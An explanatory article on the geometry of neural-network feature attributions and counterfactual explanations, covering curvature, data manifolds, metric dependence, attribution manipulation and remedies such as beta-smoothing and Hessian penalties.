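# The geometry of attribution and counterfactual explanations for neural networks

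## What do attributions and counterfactuals explain, and what does geometry describe?

Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations each explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution scores each input feature by its part in the model's output. A counterfactual explanation is a second input, realistic and close to the first, that the model classifies differently. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan and might use an explanation to show that the refusal was not based on an illegal feature. Both kinds of explanation depend on the shape of the function that the model computes, which geometry describes.

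### Two questions about one prediction

A classifier is a function g that takes a list of d numbers, the input features, and returns K scores, one per class. For a photograph, the features are pixel values; for a loan application, they might be income and debt. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Most attribution methods deal with one score at a time, usually the predicted class's score, and f(x) denotes that score at the input x.

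People use attributions to learn which features mattered and by how much, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of asking how much each feature influenced the decision on a particular loan applicant. A counterfactual describes what would have to change for the decision to be different. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted them if they earned £45,000. Both kinds of explanation describe only the model. A higher income would change the bank's decision, but neither method determines whether it would make the applicant more likely to repay, which is a causal question.

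An invented scoring rule makes the definitions concrete. Let income and debt be in thousands of pounds, let

score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2.5,

and let the bank approve at zero or above. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores −1.5 and gets a refusal.

The *gradient* is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rates at which the score changes when each feature changes alone. Here it is (0.1, −0.2), which ranks debt as more important than income. *Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the feature's value and gives (3, −2), which ranks income first. Both lists are correct. The gradient measures the change in score per unit of a feature, while gradient times input measures the feature's contribution to the score relative to a value of zero. For a linear model like this one, those contributions are exact, and adding them to the constant term gives the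 score (3 − 2 − 2.5 = −1.5).

The counterfactual, in its simplest form, is the nearest input with another prediction. Wachter and colleagues search for it by minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

over candidate inputs x′, where y′ is the desired score, d is a distance, and λ is a weight that they raise until x′ comes close enough to the desired score. Nothing in this formula keeps x′ realistic, which is a separate demand. With ordinary straight-line distance, the refused applicant's nearest approval lies at an income of £33,000 and a debt of £4,000. Wachter and colleagues suggest a different distance, which adds up the absolute changes after dividing each by the feature's typical spread in the data. If incomes typically vary by £15,000 and debts by £4,000, raising income alone becomes the cheapest route, and the answer is £45,000 with the debt untouched.

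### Why a ReLU network consists of linear pieces

Unlike the scoring rule, whose gradient is the same everywhere, a neural network has a gradient that varies with the input. Two matrices of derivatives describe how its scores and gradients change. The *Jacobian* J holds the first derivatives of all K scores. Its entry in row k and column i is ∂gₖ/∂xᵢ, so each row is the gradient of one class score. For a small step v, Jv approximates the change in the scores. The *Hessian* H holds the second derivatives of one score f, with entries ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, and Hv approximates the change in that score's gradient over the step. For example, the score f = x₁x₂ has gradient (1, 1) at the point (1, 1). Raising x₁ by 0.5 changes the gradient to (1, 1.5). The score becomes more sensitive to x₂, even though x₂ has not changed, because the off-diagonal entries of H are nonzero.

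Many networks have a structure that makes their Hessian zero almost everywhere. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) explains this structure for networks built on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function max(u, 0). Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, w·x + b, and applies the ReLU to it. The points where w·x + b = 0 form a line if there are two input features, and a hyperplane if there are more. On one side of it the unit outputs zero, and on the other it outputs w·x + b unchanged. Together, the hyperplanes of all the first-layer units divide the input space into convex tiles. Within a tile, the same units stay active, so each ReLU multiplies its input by one or zero, and the layer is an affine map, a linear map plus a constant. Later layers subdivide the tiles further. Their hyperplanes, traced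 back to the input space, fold wherever they cross a hyperplane from an earlier layer. Composing affine maps gives another affine map, so on each of the final tiles the whole network is f(x) = a·x + c with fixed a and c, and the pieces join without jumps.

The function f = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0) is about the smallest example. Its tiles are the four quadrants of the plane, with gradients (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0).

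Real networks have very many tiles. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) counted the tiles on a plane through three training images of different classes. A small classifier of handwritten digits, with about 67,000 parameters in its main part, had 12,817 tiles on the plane, and a somewhat larger classifier of clothing images had 78,178. Inside each tile, the gradient is constant and the Hessian is zero. The gradient changes only at the seams, where it jumps and the Hessian does not exist. Balestriero and colleagues note that a probabilistic version of the analysis extends to many smooth activation functions. The analysis does not fully cover transformers, the architecture behind current language models, though transformers contain such networks as building blocks.

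### Level sets, boundaries and curvature

A *level set* contains all inputs on which f takes the same value. With two features, it is a contour line, as on a hiking map. Every contour of the loan rule is straight. The contour f = 1 of the four-quadrant function runs vertically up the line x₁ = 1 to (1, 0), then diagonally to (0, 1), then horizontally to the left.

The gradient is perpendicular to the level set. If a smooth curve γ(t) stays inside the level set, then f(γ(t)) equals a constant c for every t, so its derivative is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative is ∇f · γ′(t), so the gradient is perpendicular to the curve's direction γ′(t). Directions along the level set are called its *tangent* directions, and directions perpendicular to all of them are called its *normal* directions, so the gradient is a normal vector of the level set. In the example, the gradient on the diagonal stretch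 is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to that stretch.

The *decision boundary* between two classes consists of the inputs at which both receive equal scores. It is the zero level set of gₐ − g_b, which in the loan example is the straight line 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt = 2.5. In a ReLU network, the boundary is a flat hyperplane in the final layer but heavily folded in the input space. Balestriero and colleagues show this for a network that distinguishes Egyptian cats from tabby cats in images with 4,096 input dimensions.

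*Curvature* measures how fast the normal turns as one moves along the surface. On a circle of radius r, the normal turns through one radian for every distance r travelled, so the curvature is 1/r. A contour line in the plane has one curvature at each point, while a level set in d dimensions has d − 1 *principal curvatures*, one for each main bending direction. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) defines them as the eigenvalues of the map that takes a tangent step to the resulting change in the scaled gradient n = ∇f/‖∇f‖. Along a tangent direction u of length one, the curvature is uᵀHu/‖∇f‖ up to a sign, where H is the Hessian of f, so a weak gradient magnifies the curvature. In the four-quadrant example, the curvature is zero along each straight stretch, and the normal jumps by 45 degrees at each corner.

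### The data manifold is an assumption

Realistic inputs occupy only a small part of a classifier's input space. In the case of images, most arrangements of pixel values look like static. The *manifold hypothesis* is that realistic inputs lie on or near a smooth surface, the *data manifold*, with far fewer dimensions than the input has features. Anders and colleagues state this as an assumption of their theorems and give a two-dimensional example. If everyone pays 40 per cent of income in tax, all real applicants lie on a straight line in the plane of income and tax. The tangent direction is (1, 0.4). The normal direction is (0.4, −1), and a step that way leads to an applicant whose tax does not match their income. Such points are *off-manifold*, and the training data contain no information about them.

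Any change to an input splits into a tangent part and a normal part. If the income rises by £1,000 and the tax stays the same, then by Pythagoras the tangent part, which lies along the line, makes up 86 per cent of the squared length of the change, and the normal part makes up the other 14 per cent. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses a fraction of this kind to score counterfactual images, treating a high tangent share as a sign of realism.

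*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. Camera position and lighting account for three degrees of freedom. Six of the estimates fell between 3.5 and 6, and the highest was 25.7. For images of the handwritten digit 1, with 784 pixels and a supposed dimension of 8 to 11, the estimates ran from about 8 to 85. Every estimate is small compared with the number of pixels, which is consistent with the assumption of a low-dimensional surface, but the estimates vary too much to give a precise dimension. The images also may not all lie on one surface. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence from Brown and colleagues that images of different classes lie on separate, disconnected surfaces, possibly with different dimensions.

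*Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that for any finite table of distances between points, there is a smooth two-dimensional surface that reproduces it almost exactly, provided the surface can have as many holes and as odd a shape as the data require. Saying only that data lie on a smooth low-dimensional surface therefore rules out almost no finite dataset. The claim rules out more when it also limits how large the surface is, how tightly it bends and how near its separate parts come to one another.

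### Distance, steepness and units

"Nearest", "steepest" and "at right angles" all depend on how we measure length. A *metric* defines length by assigning a symmetric matrix G(x) to each point x. A small step v from x then has squared length vᵀG(x)v, which is positive for every nonzero step. If G is the identity matrix, this is Pythagoras' theorem. For other choices, the steps of length one form an ellipse instead of a circle, and the ellipse may change from place to place. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) describes the effect as making steps of the same coordinate size short in some directions and long in others.

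The direction of steepest increase depends on this choice. Write p for the list of partial derivatives. A small step v raises f by p·v, and the steepest direction is the v that makes p·v largest among all steps with vᵀGv = 1. At the maximum the method of Lagrange multipliers requires p = 2λGv for some number λ, and solving for v gives

v ∝ G⁻¹p.

The steepest direction under a metric G is G⁻¹p, where p is the ordinary gradient. The two directions coincide only in special cases, such as when G is a multiple of the identity. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line perpendicular to the contours on a map. This method works on a faithful map, but on a sheared map it produces a different route over the same mountain. The earlier proof about level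 sets still holds, because p·u = 0 for every tangent direction u under any metric. But reading that equation as a right angle assumes that G is the identity. Under a general G, the direction at right angles to the level set is G⁻¹p.

A change of units is the simplest case. Multiplying a feature by c divides the partial derivative with respect to it by c. Suppose the bank switches to recording debt in pounds but keeps income in thousands of pounds. The applicant and every decision stay the same, and the explanations are as follows.

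| | Debt in thousands of pounds | Debt in pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (income, debt) | (0.1, −0.2) | (0.1, −0.0002) |
| Gradient times input | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
| Nearest approval, straight-line distance | income £33,000, debt £4,000 | income about £45,000, debt £9,999.97 |

Debt falls from the more important feature to a negligible one, and the advice changes from paying off most of the debt to paying off three pence of it. Converting G along with the units would prevent this, because G⁻¹p then describes the same real-world step in either system. But someone still has to decide how many pounds of debt count as the same distance as one pound of income. Dividing each feature by its mean or maximum does not avoid that choice, because, as Surace and colleagues observe, it replaces one arbitrary constant with another.

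Sundararajan and Najmi formally require that attributions not depend on units or zero points, so a temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The gradient depends on the unit. If a model's output rises by 0.09 per degree Celsius, it rises by only 0.05 per degree Fahrenheit. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects for the unit but not for the zero point, so a temperature of 20 °C gets 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, while the same temperature written as 68 °F gets 0.05 × 68 = 3.4. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found the same problem in digit classifiers that differ only in whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Their gradients were identical, but their gradient-times-input maps were not. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that rewriting a network's internal weights leaves its input gradients unchanged as long as the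 network still computes the same function.

Counterfactuals have the same problem because they depend on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race, then looked for the changes that would bring a student to an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, plain squared distance led to an exam score of 45.9 and a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. After they adjusted the distance for the spread of each feature, the result was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. The choice of distance can even reverse the advice, as in a loan example in *FOCUS* (2019), where one distance function led to raising a credit feature and another to lowering it, for the same person and model.

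A metric also determines which paths are short. A *geodesic* is a path in which every sufficiently short stretch is the shortest route between its ends. If the data lie on a circle of radius 1, the straight line between two points a quarter-turn apart has length 1.41 but leaves the circle. The shorter arc between them is a geodesic of length 1.57. The longer arc, of length 4.71, is also a geodesic, because each short stretch of it is the shortest route along the circle.

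One way to choose G is to derive it from a map. A *pullback metric* measures a small step by how much it changes the map's output. If the map has Jacobian J, a small step v moves the output by Jv, whose squared length is vᵀJᵀJv, so G = JᵀJ. For example, the map that sends (z₁, z₂) to (3z₁, z₂) makes a step along the first axis three times as long as an equal step along the second. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from points in a low-dimensional *latent space*. Two latent points are then close if the image changes little along a path between them. The classifier itself can also serve as the map. However, a digit classifier has 784 input pixels and only ten scores, so at each point there are at least 774 independent directions in which no score changes to first order. Steps in those directions have length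 zero, so JᵀJ has no inverse and the formula for the steepest direction must be modified.

### Four faults

These quantities bear on four known faults of explanations. First, attributions are unstable. Dombrowski and colleagues altered images imperceptibly to produce whatever attribution map they wanted, while leaving the network's output almost unchanged. Second, models that are equivalent on all the data can disagree in their attributions, because the data don't determine how a model behaves in the normal directions. Third, methods such as Integrated Gradients add up gradients along a path from a reference input called the baseline, and Sarpong and Commey stress that the resulting scores vary with the baseline and the path. Fourth, the nearest image with a different label often differs from the original by what looks like faint noise, which makes it an adversarial example rather than an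 explanation. Wachter and colleagues suspected that such images lie slightly outside the "space of real-images".

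## Why can a tiny change to an input alter its attribution but not the prediction?

The gradient of a score can change direction sharply along a level set, a set of inputs that all have the same score. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2019 after an experiment with VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. For each of six attribution methods, they imperceptibly altered 100 randomly chosen photographs, aiming to give each one the attribution map of another photograph. The resulting maps closely matched their targets under all six methods. In one example, a picture of a dog received the map of a cat picture. No photograph changed class, and the class probabilities typically moved by about a thousandth. Three other image networks gave comparable results.

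Three of the six methods use gradients directly (the gradient itself, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients). The other three (guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation, and pattern attribution) pass relevance back through the network layer by layer under modified rules. The manipulation worked on all six methods, but the mathematics below covers only the gradient.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had already shown that invisible changes to an image can move importance away from the highest-ranked pixels or into a chosen region. They used 512 ImageNet photographs and a smaller network, and required only that the predicted label stay the same, whereas the 2019 experiment reproduced entire maps and held all the class scores nearly constant. They were concerned about cases such as a pathology image that a network correctly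 calls malignant. If the attribution highlights the wrong part of the tissue, the doctor may take the biopsy from there.

The gradient map of the altered dog picture is still a correct gradient. It describes how the network would respond to further small changes to that exact image, but it doesn't necessarily hold for other images that look the same.

### How fast the normal turns

VGG-16 takes 150,528 input features (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) and outputs 1,000 class scores, so at least 149,528 independent input directions leave every score unchanged to first order. Small steps in those directions follow the level set of the winning score. The gradient is perpendicular to this level set, so it changes direction faster where the level set curves more sharply.

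The principal curvatures describe this turning through the scaled gradient n = ∇f/‖∇f‖, which preserves the relative importance of the features. They are defined by the *Weingarten map*, which sends a tangent direction u to −Dᵤn, where Dᵤn is the rate at which n changes along u. The result is also tangent because n·n equals 1 everywhere, so its derivative 2n·Dᵤn is zero and Dᵤn has no component along n.

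Differentiating n along u gives Hu/‖∇f‖ plus a multiple of ∇f. Multiplying by another tangent direction v removes that multiple, because v is perpendicular to ∇f. This leaves

v · Dᵤn = vᵀHu / ‖∇f‖.

Swapping u and v makes no difference because the Hessian H is symmetric. The Weingarten map is therefore symmetric too, so its eigenvalues, the principal curvatures, are real.

We can check the formula on f = x₁x₂. At (1, 1) the gradient is (1, 1), with length 1.41, and the only tangent direction is (1, −1)/√2. The formula gives a curvature of 0.71. The point (1.1, 0.909) is also on the level set f = 1, at a distance of 0.135, so the normal should turn by about 0.71 × 0.135 = 0.096 radians, or 5.5 degrees, between the two points. The gradient at the second point is (0.909, 1.1), which is 5.4 degrees from the original gradient.

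The main theorem turns this local rate into a limit on the total change. It concerns networks that use the *softplus* function,

softplus(u) = log(1 + e^(βu)) / β,

which is a rounded ReLU that approaches the real one as β grows. Take a point p and a small neighbourhood around it. Assume that the part of the level set inside the neighbourhood is connected and that the gradient there has length at least c, for some positive c. Then for every point q on that part,

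‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λₘₐₓ| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q).

Here λₘₐₓ is the largest absolute principal curvature on that part of the level set, d(p, q) is the geodesic distance along it, and C depends on c and the network's weights.

The first inequality comes from adding up the changes in n along the shortest path on the surface from q to p, since each short step of length s changes n by at most |λₘₐₓ|s. The second comes from the network's Hessian, which is a sum of terms that each contain one second derivative of a softplus. That derivative is at most β/4, so the Hessian is at most β times a constant. Dividing by the gradient's length, which is at least c, bounds the curvature.

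The distance in the theorem can be large even when the change is invisible. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every feature of a VGG-16 input changes by one level out of 255, nobody would see the change, but its length is √150,528/255, or about 1.5. On a surface that bends with a radius of 1, moving that far can turn the normal by almost 90 degrees. The path along a curved level set can also be much longer than the straight line between its ends.

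The theorem gives an upper limit, and the actual change may be far smaller. On a long, thin cylinder, the normal turns quickly around the circumference but not at all along the length. Fine ripples can also have high curvature while the normal barely turns. The curve y = 0.00001 sin(1000x) has a curvature of 10 at its crests, but its slope never exceeds 0.01, so its normal stays within 0.6 degrees of vertical. Over a path of length 1, the theorem's limit is a change of 10, which is uninformative because two unit vectors can differ by at most 2. The actual change never exceeds 0.02. Low curvature therefore guarantees a stable gradient, but the gradient can also be stable where curvature is high. Lowering the curvature and repeating the manipulation gives better evidence that curvature causes the problem.

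### A corner in two dimensions

The function g = |x| + y contains two ReLUs, because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). Its level set g = 1 is an upside-down V with its peak at (0, 1). The gradient is (−1, 1) on the left side and (1, 1) on the right, so the normal to the level set turns by 90 degrees at x = 0. The points (−0.001, 0.999) and (0.001, 0.999) have the same score and lie 0.002 apart, but the gradient attribution to x is −1 at the first and +1 at the second.

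A map that displays only absolute values would hide this change, but it would show the change if the same roof were rotated by 45 degrees. In the rotated coordinates a and b, the function is √2 · max(a, b), and its gradient is (√2, 0) where a is larger and (0, √2) where b is larger. Crossing the ridge therefore moves the entire attribution from one feature to the other. Ghorbani and colleagues sketch the same situation for a network whose contours consist of many nearly straight pieces, and conclude that inputs near the joins are especially fragile.

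*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) uses a function similar to this one to extend the analysis to ReLU networks, which have no ordinary Hessian at the corners. The paper treats the second derivative of a ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike at zero. Integrating over the spike gives a finite jump in the gradient, which can be larger when the weights are larger. The total change in the gradient along a path is the sum of the jumps at the corners it crosses.

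Replacing each ReLU in g with a softplus rounds off the ridge. The gradient becomes (tanh(βx/2), 1), which changes smoothly from (−1, 1) to (1, 1). At x = 0, the gradient is (0, 1), which has length 1, and each softplus contributes β/4 to the second derivative, so the curvature is β/2 and the bending radius is 2/β.

| | Bending radius at the ridge | Turn between x = −0.001 and x = 0.001 | Gradient at x = 1 |
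|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 90° | (1, 1) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.02 | 5.7° | (1, 1) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 2 | 0.06° | (0.46, 1) |

With β = 100, the gradient is still sensitive near the ridge but matches the original function's gradient almost everywhere else. With β = 1, the gradient is very stable, but at x = 1 its x-component is less than half the true slope.

### Smoothing only the explanation

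In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a remedy called *β-smoothing*, which replaces ReLUs with softplus functions only while computing the attribution, without changing the trained network. They found that a β of around 1 works well. Lowering β on the manipulated photographs restored the original maps for every attribution method they had tried. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead. When Dombrowski and colleagues tested this, the smoothed maps were much harder to steer towards a target, though not immune.

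An older method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to β-smoothing for a network with a single ReLU unit. The slope of max(u, 0) is 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise, so the average slope over many noisy copies is the probability that u stays positive after noise is added. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve close to the normal distribution, that probability is 1/(1 + e^(−βu)), which is the slope of the softplus. Wider noise corresponds to a smaller β. If the unit computes w·x before applying the ReLU, the matching softplus has parameter β/‖w‖, because large weights amplify the noise.

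The result extends to g = |x| + y, which adds two such units. Near the ridge, about half of the noisy copies land on each side, and the slopes of +1 and −1 cancel. The result does not extend to deeper networks, where later layers process the noise further. There, the evidence that the two methods are similar is that they produce similar-looking maps and resist manipulation about equally well. SmoothGrad needs one pass through the network for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50, while β-smoothing needs only one.

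A NeurIPS reviewer asked Dombrowski and colleagues how a map from a network with different activations could still explain the original network. In the example, moving x by one unit in either direction from 0.001 raises g by about 1, so an average slope near zero is a fair summary at that scale. At x = 1, however, the slope of 0.46 is wrong for any change that keeps x to the right of the ridge. β sets how large a neighbourhood the attribution describes, and the theorem doesn't determine which size a user needs.

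In deep networks the difference can be much greater than in the example. The 2019 paper reports that, for the network DenseNet-121, softplus maps at the usual starting value of β = 10 did not resemble the ReLU maps. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) swapped softplus functions with β = 1 into a trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. Its accuracy on a ten-class dataset fell from 77 to 10 per cent, the level of guessing. The attributions became almost perfectly stable, but they described a function that could no longer classify images. β-smoothing makes the swap only to compute the explanation, so the deployed network would keep its accuracy, but a user would be reading an explanation of the altered network.

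One likely reason is that softplus is always larger than the ReLU, and the excess builds up with depth. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) shows that applying softplus n times to zero gives log(n + 1)/β. With β = 1, 50 applications turn zero into 3.9, while a ReLU leaves it at zero.

The reviewer's objection only partly applies to SmoothGrad, because every gradient in its average comes from the deployed network. But those gradients are computed at noisy images, which may lie off the data manifold.

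### Retraining the model

The explanation and the model match again if the smoother network also makes the predictions, so in 2020 Dombrowski and colleagues moved the smoothing into training. They proved a more general bound, which applies to any path, whether or not it stays on a level set. The gradient changes along the path by at most the path's length times the largest Hessian norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). For a network with smooth activations, a second bound limits the Hessian in terms of the weights and the activations' derivatives.

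These bounds suggest three changes to training. *Weight decay* shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Softplus activations with a small β limit the second derivatives. A *Hessian penalty* adds the squared Hessian norm to the training loss. Computing that norm exactly would take one backward pass per pixel, so the penalty uses an estimate, the squared length of Hv for a random vector v, which on average equals the squared norm. A single draw of v per image gave an error of about 6 per cent.

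They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, tiny photographs in ten classes, and compared gradient maps before and after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range. A correlation of 1 between the two maps means the map kept its pattern.

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of gradient maps | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.8% | 0.32 | – |
| ReLU, weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 | – |
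| Softplus (β = 10), weight decay | 88.8% | 0.49 | 91.7 |
| The same with Hessian penalty 10⁻⁶ | 88.2% | 0.73 | 17.7 |
| The same with Hessian penalty 10⁻⁴ | 86.5% | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| The same with Hessian penalty 10⁻² | 82.7% | 0.90 | 0.4 |

The network with the weakest penalty in the table has more stable maps and higher accuracy than the plain ReLU network, but the higher accuracy comes from weight decay. Compared with the softplus network that has weight decay and no penalty, the weakest penalty lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and the strongest by 6. Almost all of the gain in stability comes before accuracy drops much, and the last increase in the penalty lowers accuracy by nearly four points while raising the correlation by only 0.02. These figures were measured with random noise, so they do not show how well the retrained networks would resist a deliberate manipulation, in which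 an attacker searches for the worst direction.

Other attribution methods also became more stable. With weight decay, softplus and the weakest penalty in the table, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation. A method that returned the same map for every image would score 1, so the high starting value for layer-wise relevance propagation is not necessarily a merit. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier findings that some attribution methods produce attractive maps that barely depend on the model.

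Training with softplus does not guarantee lower curvature, as the NeurIPS reviewer suspected. A softplus with β = 100 is the same function as one with β = 1 whose input is multiplied by 100 and whose output is divided by 100, so training could undo the effect of a small β by changing the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues prove this equivalence but find that training does not undo the effect in practice. With the same weight decay and no Hessian penalty, lowering β from 10 to 0.5 reduced the average Hessian norm from 91.7 to 16.8, while the average weight norm fell only from 11.2 to 10.6. Accuracy fell from 88.8 to 85.4 per cent.

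The Hessian norm is also an imperfect guide to stability. Two of their networks had similar norms, 9.5 and 8.5, and similar accuracies, but correlations of 0.64 and 0.84. Strong weight decay lowered the norm in the first, and a Hessian penalty lowered it in the second. Weight decay probably shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian, and a small change is enough to turn a short gradient in a new direction. The formula for the principal curvatures accounts for this by dividing by ‖∇f‖.

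Srinivas and colleagues use the same division in their method. They define *normalised curvature* as the Hessian's largest stretching factor divided by the sum of the gradient's length and a tiny constant, which prevents division by zero. Multiplying a model's output by ten multiplies both the stretching factor and the gradient's length by ten, so the ratio stays essentially the same. It should, because the level sets keep their shape. If the tiny constant is ignored, the ratio is also an upper limit on every principal curvature.

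To reduce it without computing Hessians, they prove that a network's normalised curvature is at most a weighted sum of its layers' curvatures, in which steep earlier layers magnify the bending of later ones. They then control each part:

- Their activation is a softplus shifted to pass through zero, which stops the build-up with depth. As β falls towards zero, it approaches the straight line u/2, whereas the ordinary softplus grows without limit.
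- Each activation layer learns its own β, and training penalises large values.
- The linear layers have a maximum slope of exactly 1, and a further penalty limits the rescaling in the normalisation layers between them.

The limits on slope restrict the loophole the reviewer pointed out, because the weights can no longer grow freely to compensate for a small β. Srinivas and colleagues report much lower curvature and more stable gradients than in standard networks, with similar accuracy. Their method uses a fraction of the computation needed for adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs. They leave out self-attention, the component that distinguishes transformers.

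Retraining overcomes the objection about explaining a different function only when the decisions being explained come from the new model. If a bank has already refused applicants using an unstable model, it cannot explain those refusals by training a smoother one, because the smoother model might have produced different decisions.

### A larger learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues lower the curvature by training with larger steps, without adding a penalty or changing the activations. Their argument starts with gradient descent on a one-dimensional loss. Near a minimum with second derivative a, a step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηa. The error shrinks only if a is below 2/η, so gradient descent with large steps cannot settle in sharply curved minima. Earlier work extends this limit to the weights of a whole network trained by stochastic gradient descent.

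Attributions depend on curvature with respect to the inputs, so the argument must also connect the weights to the inputs. Since the first layer multiplies inputs by weights, a network that reacts weakly to changes in its weights also tends to react weakly to changes in its inputs. An existing theorem makes this precise, up to a factor that measures the strength of each layer's signal relative to its sensitivity. The proof that a larger learning rate lowers the largest input curvature on average assumes that training has nearly converged and that this factor does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues support the second assumption with a test on a three-layer network for handwritten digits.

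In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-50 from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured sensitivity by searching for the small perturbation that most changes the direction of the attribution. A sensitivity of 0 means no change in direction, and 2 means a complete reversal.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.005 | 77% | 0.61 |
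| Softplus swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Learning rate 0.5 | 83% | 0.10 |

Raising the learning rate a hundredfold lowered the average change from about 36 degrees to about 6, and accuracy rose. Penalizing the input gradient did about as well but made training roughly four times slower. Some of the gain in accuracy may arise because the baseline could have been stronger: Mehrpanah and colleagues kept its learning rate low enough for every competing method to train.

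Their measurements also involve a somewhat different kind of bending than the corner in |x| + y. They compute attributions for the logarithm of the class probability, which has a nonzero Hessian even in a ReLU network. Inside each linear tile, all of that curvature comes from the final step, which converts scores into probabilities. The seams between tiles add nothing to it, so a search guided by these second derivatives may miss a perturbation just across a seam that changes the attribution more. Random perturbations avoid this problem, and with them the improvement was smaller, from 0.23 to 0.15.

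Results on other datasets and networks are mixed. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, the larger learning rate lowered the sensitivity of the gradient from 0.35 to 0.24 but raised that of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.14. The gradient penalty, which worked well on Imagenette, raised the gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 from 0.35 to 0.57. For a vision transformer on Imagenette, sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07, after Mehrpanah and colleagues gave the final layer a lower learning rate to keep training stable. It barely changed for a small transformer on STL-10, a dataset with few training images.

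Not every attribution method depends on curvature. Some methods for transformers use the *attention weights*, the proportions in which the network combines information from different parts of an image, instead of gradients. The larger learning rate raised the sensitivity of one such method, attention rollout, from 0.12 to 0.35. Mehrpanah and colleagues trace this to the requirement that the weights sum to one. A larger learning rate lets the weights concentrate on a few parts of the image, and a perturbation can then shift them much further than if they had to stay close to uniform.

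## How can models that agree on all the data have different attributions?

Realistic inputs reveal a model's slope only in the directions in which they vary. Suppose that every realistic input has two features with x₂ = 2x₁, and compare the models

f = x₁ and fₖ = x₁ + k(2x₁ − x₂),

where k can be any number. The bracket is zero everywhere on the data line, so the models give the same output for every realistic input, and no training or test set can separate them. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (1 + 2k, −k). If k = −0.5, the second gradient is (0, 0.5), and the whole attribution has moved from x₁ to x₂. If k = 1,000, it is (2001, −1000).

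Both models are linear, so curvature can't explain the difference in their attributions, and averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input changes nothing. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) confirms this with a similar pair of models, for a time series whose second value is a fixed multiple of its first. One model ignores the first value, and the other model gives the same outputs on all the data. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and a variant of Integrated Gradients for time series all gave the first value a score of zero for the model that ignores it and 0.20 to 0.25 for the other.

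### What the data determine

Let γ(t) be a smooth curve of realistic inputs, and suppose that two models f and g give the same score at every point on it. Differentiating f(γ(t)) = g(γ(t)) gives ∇f · γ′(t) = ∇g · γ′(t), so the two gradients have the same component in every tangent direction. Because the curve stays on the data manifold, the equation does not constrain the normal components. In the example, the tangent direction is (1, 2), and its dot product with either gradient is 1. This constraint still rules out some attributions, since no value of k makes both attribution scores negative.

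The argument requires the models to have equal scores, and equal labels constrain their gradients much less. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) starts with any two-class classifier and any unrelated bounded function. It shifts the unrelated function up or down by a constant in each decision region until its sign matches the classifier's label. The resulting model assigns the same label as the classifier to every possible input, but it has the unrelated function's gradient everywhere except near the decision boundary, so even the tangent components of the two models' gradients can differ.

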